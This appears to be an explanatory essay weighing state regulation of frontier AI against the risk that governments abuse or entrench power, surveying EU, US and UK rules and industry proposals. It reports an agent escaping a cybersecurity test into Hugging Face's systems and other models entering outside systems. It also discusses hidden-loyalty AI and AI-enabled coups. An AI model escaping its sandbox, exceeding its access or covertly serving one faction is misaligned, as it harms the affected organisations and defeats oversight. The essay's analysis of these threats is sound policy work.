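# Should AI governance rely on state regulation when governments may abuse or entrench their power?

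## What is being decided, and who regulates AI now

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and practices through which a society tries to control how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them. Most proposals would give public officials some power to inspect those models, delay their release or refuse a permit. A regulator strong enough to stop a dangerous model may also be strong enough to punish a critic or favour an ally. A weaker regulator threatens critics less but may fail to stop the model, which leaves the decision to release it with a company that voters cannot remove.

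Both halves of this dilemma concern power, which Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Power concentration is the gathering of political, military or economic control by a few actors whom others can do little to check. Stead and Hobbs call it extreme and AI-driven only if AI lets one actor or a small group acquire the power, that actor or group severely disempowers most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

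Governments and companies can both fit that description. Heads of state have needed generals and senior officials who might turn on them, and chief executives have needed boards. Loyal AI systems could weaken either restraint. Withholding a power from government does not by itself disperse it, because some companies already hold a strong position. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in early 2026, and say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

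A more familiar danger is self-entrenchment, in which officeholders use their powers to make themselves harder to remove. Governments can do this without AI, for example by sending tax inspectors to an opponent's newspaper. An AI regulator would be another such tool, and it would matter more as the industry became more important.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about who should govern AI tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

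One question is whether a country's own government should be the main regulator. State regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces ("the state" here means government in general, while "US state" means one like California or Illinois). Someone can support state regulation and still want that authority to have few powers. Federal countries must also decide which level of government should act. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed a century of American precedents, from aviation to food labels, and found that Congress has seldom overridden US state laws without replacing them with a federal rule. They think the case for federal rules is strongest for model development, because it is a national industry in which the federal government is building unusual expertise. They are mostly concerned with efficiency and competence,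 but the choice also affects the risk of abuse, since one administration would find it harder to direct fifty regulators than one.

Another question is whether governance should begin with self-regulation, meaning rules that companies write for themselves, alone or jointly, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Starting this way leaves open who holds authority in the end, because lawmakers may later write company rules into law. Distrust of government does not settle the question either, because a person may distrust companies just as much.

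Another question is whether AI governance can depend on less democratic states, where elections, courts and the press place little or no check on rulers. It arises because a worldwide limit on AI would need the cooperation of China, which has its own binding AI rules. A citizen might trust her own regulator but doubt a foreign one, or think a treaty with an autocracy could work while wanting her own government tightly constrained. Democracy in this sense is a matter of degree, and a country may become less democratic after it has built a strong AI regulator.

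### Regulatory powers in rising order

"Regulation" covers powers of very different strength, and a good deal of the disagreement turns on which of them a writer has in mind.

The mildest regulatory power is the power to require disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. An official with this power can fine a company for failing to disclose, and may learn things that rivals and journalists do not know. The official's leverage is modest as long as the duty applies to every company above a threshold and the public can read what they disclose. It grows if the official can send extra questions to one company but not its competitor.

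A power to require audits lets governments have someone check whether a developer's published account is true. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer keeps its risks acceptably low. That body could see unredacted records at any time. Officials would gain leverage by choosing who may audit and by shaping what counts as a pass. The bill's benchmark is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest people could disagree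 about whether the same model meets it.

A power to block or recall lets an official stop a model outright. The FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill ties catastrophic risk to specified dangers, such as help with a weapon or a model's escape from control, that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then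 go to court. Congress would receive every order.

Those limits narrow discretionary power, meaning authority that an official may use case by case with few published criteria or duties to give reasons. The department would still have leverage, because a company that wins its hearing may already have lost several weeks in a market where a few weeks' delay matters. Companies would know this before any order is issued, so a private hint from the department could be enough to make them comply. Penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation would also make defiance expensive.

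Licensing requires a company to wait for an official's approval, whereas a recall power lets it proceed until an official objects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors this way, and Fu and Phillips-Robins cite it, along with the drug regulator, as a case where Congress wanted scientific expertise in one place. Even if the legal test for a licence is reasonable, an official can favour some companies by delaying other companies' applications. Courts have little to review while an application is pending, because the official hasn't made a decision.

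At the top of the order, the government owns or directs the developers. Nuclear technology is again an example. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government owned the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it, and private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. Officials with this kind of control decide what the technology is for and who may use it, and there is no longer a separate company with its own lawyers to resist an improper instruction.

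Officials can also get some of this influence without the formal powers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the board of the chip maker Nvidia said in November 2026 that it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive, then reversed itself within a week after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors. Declining to create a licensing agency therefore does not by itself prevent a government from influencing its country's AI industry.

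### Regulatory capture and political misuse

Two kinds of failure recur in this debate, regulatory capture and political misuse. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises. The usual signs are leniency or a rule so expensive to follow that only established firms can comply. Political misuse occurs when those in government use a regulator for their own benefit. The sign to look for is uneven treatment, such as a long audit for a company whose founder funds the opposition and a quick approval for one whose founder does not.

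Distance from ministers protects a regulator from political misuse. But companies can more easily win over a regulator that no minister can correct and that relies on them for data and future staff. Close political supervision makes this harder but makes political misuse easier. Courts, published reasons for decisions, and rules that apply equally to every firm help against both problems.

An outsider may not be able to tell which failure has occurred, or whether either has. Lau and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected chip smuggling until Nvidia's legal team contacted them. The case then passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. House Democrats have since opened an inquiry into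 whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions. So far the public record does not establish that the company swayed the department, which would be capture, or that officials went easy on Nvidia because its chief executive was close to the president, which would be better described as political misuse.

### Who holds which powers in late 2026

No authority in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom licenses frontier developers. The EU has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, a broad class that includes the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and require a provider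 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. The Act sets heavier penalties for uses it bans outright. One such ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the AI Office both enforce that ban.

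So far the Commission has used its milder powers over general-purpose models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists that the Office had asked the main AI companies about their safety measures, their use of outside experts to test models and their monitoring of models already on the market. On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*).

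In July an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own over many steps, broke out of a cybersecurity test through an unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Virkkunen conceded that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, although the law obliges companies to report them. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that formal investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

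Whether the AI Act covers these cases is disputed. Some legal experts say it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. That reading is plausible enough given what happened to Hugging Face, but it is a regulator's view of its own power, and no court has tested it yet.

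In the United States, the binding rules on frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employee whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety protocols and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. While the bill was pending, Fu and Phillips-Robins noted that it would also have barred the release of models posing "unreasonable" risks. Governor Kathy Hochul secured amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so both laws now rely mainly on disclosure. California and Illinois have also passed laws on outside audits.

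In early December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute. A Utah legislator said states stepped in because Congress had not acted, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The FRONTIER Act was introduced and sent to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As introduced, it would bar states from imposing their own new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to her changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the presidency remains Republican, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI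 Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

In the meantime, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump justified the light touch by saying that the country owes its lead to its industry's talent and should not stifle it with burdensome rules. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Even so, Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* calls it the federal government's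 most far-reaching venture into the AI market to date. In the autumn, several developers also signed a voluntary White House accord.

Federal prosecutors can use ordinary criminal and civil law in AI cases, and control over those cases is becoming more centralised. A memorandum of 13 October set up a Justice Department task force on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. At the task force's request, other parts of the department should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges or finalise a settlement, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department's stated purpose is to coordinate enforcement and protect American technology from misuse. The arrangement would serve that purpose, but it would also let a few senior appointees know early which companies may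 face investigation or charges.

Since a 2023 government white paper, the United Kingdom has left AI largely to its existing regulators. The data protection authority, for instance, deals with AI that involves personal data. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release when developers agree to share them, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release.

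## The case for relying on binding law

People can support binding law for AI without trusting governments. Supporters argue that companies will not protect the public enough unless compelled to, and that a government acting under a statute is easier to correct than either a company or a government acting without a statute. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives three reasons why policymakers should not rely on self-regulation: developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, their systems have harmful effects on other people, and democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society.

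### External harm and competition

A developer that delays a release for more testing bears the full cost in lost sales and customers, but much of the benefit goes to third parties. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of software for assessing criminal defendants before trial, where bias is more likely to hurt the defendant than the buyer. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality.

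As a hypothetical example, suppose two months of extra testing would cost a developer $200 million and cut the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. Society's expected saving is $500 million, so the testing is worth doing. But if the developer would have to pay for only a fifth of the damage, its own expected saving is $100 million, which is less than the testing costs. More generally, suppose a developer bears a share *s* of the damage *D* and can lower its probability by Δ*p* at a cost *C*. The developer gains from testing only if *s* × Δ*p* × *D* is greater than *C*, whereas society gains whenever Δ*p* × *D* is greater than *C*. A developer that follows its own interest will therefore skip every precaution that costs more than *s* × Δ*p* × *D* but less than Δ*p* × *D*.

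Competition makes this worse, because part of the $200 million comes from customers who leave for rivals during the delay. If all developers paused for the same two months, each might lose only $80 million, which is less than the $100 million that testing would save it. Yet each developer does better by skipping the test, whatever the others do. If its rivals skip the test, running it alone costs $200 million and saves $100 million. If its rivals test, skipping avoids the $80 million loss and might bring in $120 million of their business, against $100 million in expected damage. So no developer runs the test, even though all of them would be better off if they all did.

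Companies could solve the problem by promising one another to keep up their safety standards, if they could trust those promises. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, argues that such a promise isn't credible unless someone outside the company enforces it. A private agreement also binds only those who sign it, so a newcomer could stay out and take the signatories' customers. A public authority can impose the same test on every developer selling in its territory, including those that object and those founded later. Its reach is still limited, because governments face a similar choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its industry if it thinks other countries are not doing the same.

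Formal models support parts of this argument. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines a company that provides an AI model and other firms that build products on it. When each decides for itself, their safety investment differs from the level best for the industry. A minimum safety standard for the finished products never lowers anyone's investment in the model, though an overly strict one might drive the provider out of the market. The result assumes that audits work and that fines are large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that developers keep racing even as the risk of a catastrophe that would harm them all equally rises. If that model is right, the problem can arise even when the harm does not fall on outsiders.

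But competition does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all encourage safety. Liability may matter more now than it did a few years ago. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay the damages a court might award. That is plausible for a company like Anthropic, which raised money in May 2026 at a $965 billion valuation (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026). If an accident had a clear cause and did tens of billions of dollars in damage, courts could make such a company pay for most of it.

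The externality argument is stronger where harm is diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or greater than any company's assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* itself doubts that courts could assign blame for harms that arise from many AI agents interacting. It also warns of an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. Such an accident could devastate the sector, so a developer cannot fully protect itself by being careful.

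### Accountability to voters and courts

Even a developer with perfect incentives would be making decisions for people who did not choose it and cannot vote out its board the way they can vote out a government. Members of the public who think a developer released a model too early often have nowhere to appeal, whereas a company can usually ask a court to review a regulator's decision against it.

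At least one large developer accepts this in principle. OpenAI wrote in a June 2026 blueprint for federal law that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision review of the blueprint, Khan (2026) replies that lawmakers then need the capacity to develop their own policy, since merely ratifying companies' proposals would not meet the spirit of a democratic process.

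Contracts are a poor substitute for binding law. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman argues that agreements between the US military and AI companies over how the military may use their models lack the accountability, public deliberation and durability of a statute, and bind only the parties that sign them. Daniel Castro likewise thinks that neither executive pressure nor private contract terms should settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026).

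Executive orders are also less durable than statutes. A 2023 order required companies building powerful models to share safety information with the US government, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that this oversight disappeared when the administration changed. Congress would have had to vote to repeal a statute.

The argument from legitimacy has limits. People vote on many issues at once, regulators themselves are usually unelected, and a model released in California affects people who have no vote there. The argument also assumes working elections and independent courts. It supports giving public institutions the last word over companies, but it does not establish how much power any one official should have.

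### Law as a limit on officials

Critics often describe regulation as a transfer of power from companies to politicians. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed this in August 2026 in a public exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. Amodei said society faces a false choice between spreading AI widely and concentrating it, through regulation, in a few companies and politicians. He wrote that people who equate regulation with capture underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes". He compared these processes to formal courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.

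A regulator that may refuse any model it considers "unsafe" could keep a critic's company waiting and approve a friend's within a week, and nobody could prove that it treated them unequally. If the law lists the tests and the pass marks, the regulator must name a test that the critic's model failed and the friend's passed to treat them differently. If it must also give written reasons, rivals and journalists can compare them across cases. A right of appeal gives the final decision to a judge whom the regulator cannot dismiss. Officials still have power under these rules, but they will find it harder to use it for private purposes without leaving evidence.

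As Khan explains, American law already requires an agency that changes a binding rule to consult the public and give a reasoned basis for the change, under the Administrative Procedure Act. She criticises OpenAI's blueprint for leaving this process out while asking for "adaptive" institutions that update their standards over time. In her view, an adaptive body also has discretion, and the most technically capable company it oversees will have a constant opportunity to influence it.

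But AI changes faster than rules made this way, and a detailed rule can direct effort to the wrong danger. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary policies. He thinks that under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort would very likely go to unimportant items, and the list would miss some of the biggest risks. A legislature cannot revise a law as quickly or easily as a company can revise its own policy. The precise criteria that restrain officials are therefore also the most likely to go out of date, so lawmakers have to accept either some official discretion or some outdated rules.

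Amodei says that institutions, "at their best", can vest power in ideas rather than people. That condition assumes that officials obey the law and that courts make them do so.

### Powers that remain without a statute

Supporters of binding law argue that a government given no new authority over AI would still have a good deal of existing authority. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies several powers that officials might use without new legislation, including export regulations, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding, consumer protection law and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. The government can also influence AI through its purchasing. The Defense Department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026),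 its contract requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems.

These powers may have fewer safeguards than a statute written for AI. Under export law, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The government does not publish these letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. With narrow exceptions, the export-control statute (govinfo) exempts export-control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. S&P Global (2026) reports that after the department used such a letter in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, a senior official told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. The FRONTIER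 Act, by contrast, would give the developer a hearing and keep Congress informed.

Some challenges can still reach the courts despite the exemption. Within two weeks a litigant had challenged the directive, arguing that using a model over the internet is not exporting it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* But a lawsuit over the meaning of "export" is an awkward way to decide whether a model is safe. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, concludes that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to provide meaningful standards and a defined process.

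This reasoning has a gap, because a new statute would not repeal the old powers. A president who wanted to punish a company could still use an export letter, and would also have the AI regulator. Just Security makes the more modest point that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives. A statute would give well-meaning officials a better procedure, and might make any use of the old powers look suspicious. To restrain officials who mean harm, Congress would also have to make the statutory procedure the only lawful way to stop a model on safety grounds.

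### A testing regime modelled on aviation

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported disclosure laws, arguing that nobody yet knew exactly which risks to legislate against. In his June essay Amodei argues that the risks are now clear enough for stronger rules. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company says found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if designed or operated badly, and he proposes regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Frontier models would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

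Anthropic (2026) set out the details in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, which it published alongside the essay. The obligations would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved in training. A covered developer would also have to earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would test for four risks:

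- help with biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The developer would run its own tests and publish a summary. It would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish its own assessment. Companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

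The framework is more tentative than the essay about who may block a release. One option would let an agency act if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant catastrophic risk despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself, with provisional orders for emergencies. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, and require the same standards for models of equal capability.

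The comparison with aviation is loose, because the FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines may carry passengers in it, while under this option a developer would not need a certificate before each release. The agency would step in when it found a violation. This is closer to a recall power than to licensing, and with court enforcement it would give officials less freedom than the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce. OpenAI's blueprint would give them even less. Khan notes that it requires a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline.

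Under tight limits, an agency barred from using its own judgement might have no ground to act if government scientists spotted a danger that a competent evaluator had missed. Khan points out that the field has no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, both of which matter to Anthropic's list and OpenAI's. Published criteria can't restrain a regulator until someone has worked out what they should be. Anthropic also acknowledges that a mature body of independent evaluators does not exist yet.

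### Public rules against corporate power

Some supporters of binding law worry more about the power of AI companies than about accidents. In December 2025, President Trump was preparing an executive order against US states' AI laws. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, replied that regulation is necessary above all to prevent the concentration of power in trillion-dollar AI companies. They argued that blocking state laws would let those companies tell Washington what they want while leaving citizens' state representatives powerless.

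Sanders and Schneier want binding law, though they trust neither Silicon Valley nor the federal government to build or run AI in the public interest. They look to US states, which can act faster, are closer to their residents and can try different rules. They reject the complaint that companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules, arguing that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already do, and that AI companies already comply with stricter European law.

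Safety law alone may not reduce the power of AI companies as Sanders and Schneier hope. A company could pass every test for biological and cyber risk and still gain market share, computing capacity and political influence. Testing rules limit how a company may behave, but reducing its power would take other measures, such as competition law, taxation or public alternatives to its products. Sanders and Schneier themselves propose one such alternative, publicly funded AI models.

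### The objection from self-interest

The regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI ask for may suit them. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of pursuing regulatory capture by using fear to obtain rules so demanding that only Anthropic could easily comply. According to Kahn, Sacks also warns that a "DMV for AI", named after the US offices that license drivers, would create long queues and handicap the United States against China.

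Amodei replied to Baker that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He noted that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic has asked for stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, at least as Anthropic would implement it, would also hold back only the very best models. He added that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because the most capable systems need so much computing power.

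The exemptions are a fair answer for small companies, but they help less as a company grows. Khan compares audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it tries to join the frontier. Whether these requirements keep challengers out depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for them. Kahn accepts that large firms find compliance easier, but observes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food and labour rules. On China, he replies that its rules on data labelling and AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. This reply is weaker, because a labelling rule does not delay a release the way a queue for testing might.

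A proposal can be good whatever the company's motive, but the motive is a reason to read it closely. OpenAI's blueprint defines safety narrowly, as the prevention of catastrophe, and leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination. Khan calls that choice defensible but convenient for developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation up to June 2026, found that the most demanding US state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Sacks fears that large developers will win rules too strict for their rivals. The record so far suggests these developers are at least as likely to get rules they already follow, although Anthropic is asking for a power to block releases, which would go further.

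## The case that regulatory power helps a government entrench itself

Some people who distrust AI companies also oppose letting officials block AI releases. Rulers have always depended on many people who could refuse to cooperate, and these critics expect AI to greatly reduce that dependence. For now, private companies make the best AI, and they can refuse too, but a regulator with enough power over them could make refusal too damaging.

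### Rulers who need fewer people

In August 1991, a group of Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded the army and the KGB, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days. Less visible resistance also matters. A tax official can decline to open a file on an opposition newspaper, and a clerk can leak the order to open one.

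*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few people could seize power by using AI to do what would otherwise require many human supporters. The plotters could be heads of government, generals or company executives. An elected leader might seize power gradually by dismantling the checks on the office.

A government could entrench itself by using an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. A head of government who replaces analysts, drone operators and tax inspectors with AI systems no longer needs their consent. If the systems obey whoever is at the top, nobody below can refuse an unlawful order. Developers could instead build systems that refuse such orders, but only if whoever controls the design wants them to.

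Another danger is hidden loyalty, where a system seems to serve an institution but covertly serves one person who influenced its training. The institution might rely on the system for years without noticing. Company insiders are at least as well placed as officials to arrange this, because companies do the training.

The paper's remaining concern is exclusive access. If a handful of people have access to a much more capable system than anyone else and can use it for cyber operations, weapons design or political strategy, their opponents may be unable to match them or even see what they are doing.

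This argument depends on AI that can do the work of the people a government now relies on. No government can yet hold a capital city without soldiers, so the restraint of needing people to carry out orders would weaken first in surveillance, paperwork and cyber operations. The change has begun in those areas. Rozenshtein (2025) says in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that 20 people using Project Maven, the US military's AI program for analysing video, now do work that once took 2,000.

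Rozenshtein's argument concerns the American presidency, and he thinks it holds even with current AI tools or those of the next few years. A president nominally directs nearly three million employees but cannot know what most of them are doing. They can delay, misread or quietly ignore an instruction. In his view, this practical difficulty has limited presidents more than the Constitution has.

Rozenshtein describes how AI could extend a president's control to agency decisions the president never personally reviews. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check whether every agency memo fits the president's priorities. The model could also generate a presidential position on questions the president has never considered, such as guidance on organic food labels. Staff would keep it accurate by showing the president a sample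 of its decisions. Rozenshtein notes that officials have already used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email about their jobs.

AI would also let a president do more with that control. Congress wrote many harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors would ignore most minor offences. A system that flagged every visa overstay or tax error would produce far more punishment than Congress intended. Rozenshtein is mainly concerned with universal enforcement, but selective enforcement would be more useful to a ruler who wants to stay in office, because officials with a file of small violations on everyone could pursue only the people who caused trouble.

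AI would also make it cheaper for a government to try to persuade its citizens. American courts have held that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and Rozenshtein sees nothing in their decisions that would stop a president from sending each citizen a stream of tailored messages. It is less certain that such messages would persuade many people, especially if the president's opponents have similar tools.

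The concern extends beyond any one president. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to reach the federal workforce under this administration or a later one.

But a president who replaces civil servants with software may come to depend on the companies that supply it. Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight* points out that a government relying on outside suppliers for its core work becomes vulnerable to what those suppliers want, which is hard to reconcile with complete presidential control. Rozenshtein partly answers this by noting that officials used Meta's Llama on the emails. Anyone can download Llama, so Meta could not have stopped them. The leading American developers, however, mostly keep their best models on their own servers and can withdraw access, so they have some ability to refuse a government that wants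 those models.

### What a regulator adds

Suppose a developer's terms of use forbid customers to track peaceful protesters, and the interior ministry wants an exception. The ministry can offer more money, cancel its contract or look for another supplier. If the same government also licenses AI models, its licensing agency can find the safety file for the developer's next model incomplete and ask for more tests, without anyone mentioning protesters in writing. If each month of delay costs the company $300 million, its directors may decide that granting the exception is better than waiting.

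Licences can also favour the state's friends without any such plan. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short fictional scenes, includes a safety agency that keeps refusing computing power to researchers who want to study how models work, but approves large requests from defence contractors and leading AI companies because its officials regard those firms as national assets and designed the forms around their needs. The scenes do not show how often this would happen, but they illustrate a bias that a rule against corruption would miss, since everyone in the agency may be following procedure.

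Future hardware could make a licence harder to defy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes proposed chips with a usage allowance that falls with each authorised computation. Whoever controls the allowance could stop a company's work by refusing to renew it, without sending an inspector or going to court. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. The threat is years away, but a government that required the chips for safety would pass control of them to its successors.

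Regulators might also gain control over what AI models can output. China's rules on generative AI require providers to respect the state's ideology. A democratic government could impose similar control by making "accuracy" or "neutrality" a condition of approval and deciding for itself which answers about the last election were accurate. In the United States, a company could easily challenge an open order of this kind under the First Amendment, but it would find it harder to challenge a regulator's hint that a pending application might depend on its model's answers. The effect could be large if many voters ask the same few models about politics, and most of them would never learn that a developer had changed the answers.

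Safety testing gives officials privileged access to models, sometimes before release and with some safeguards removed. They need that access to test whether a model can attack a power grid. But the agency best qualified to run this test may also carry out cyber operations. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that even outside evaluators have begun to orient their work towards national-security institutions, so the people who check for dangerous capabilities may increasingly share the outlook of those who want to use them.

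A few weeks of access for testing is far from the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors describe. Testers may be able to query a model without holding a copy, and the public gets it soon afterwards. The danger is greater if officials can use a safety order to keep a model from the public indefinitely while the government goes on using it, because that could create the gap in capability that a ruler would want.

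A ruler can also control a few developers more easily than many. In another of the fictional scenes, a law forbids anyone without a licence to train models above a certain size. Useful downloadable models disappear, customers have to buy from the few licensed companies, and those companies grow until they dictate policy to the government. The scene ends with corporate rule, but a strong government could exploit the same shortage of alternatives, because three licensed companies would be easier to pressure than thirty companies and many volunteers.

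Regulatory capture and government self-entrenchment could reinforce each other if the government keeps newcomers out of the market and the protected companies give it political loyalty in return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, encouraged a federal licensing scheme for advanced models at a Senate hearing in 2023. According to The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, this alarmed smaller competitors. The head of Stability AI, which makes image generators, warned that such rules would entrench the incumbents, and the founder of Hugging Face compared them to requiring a licence to write code.

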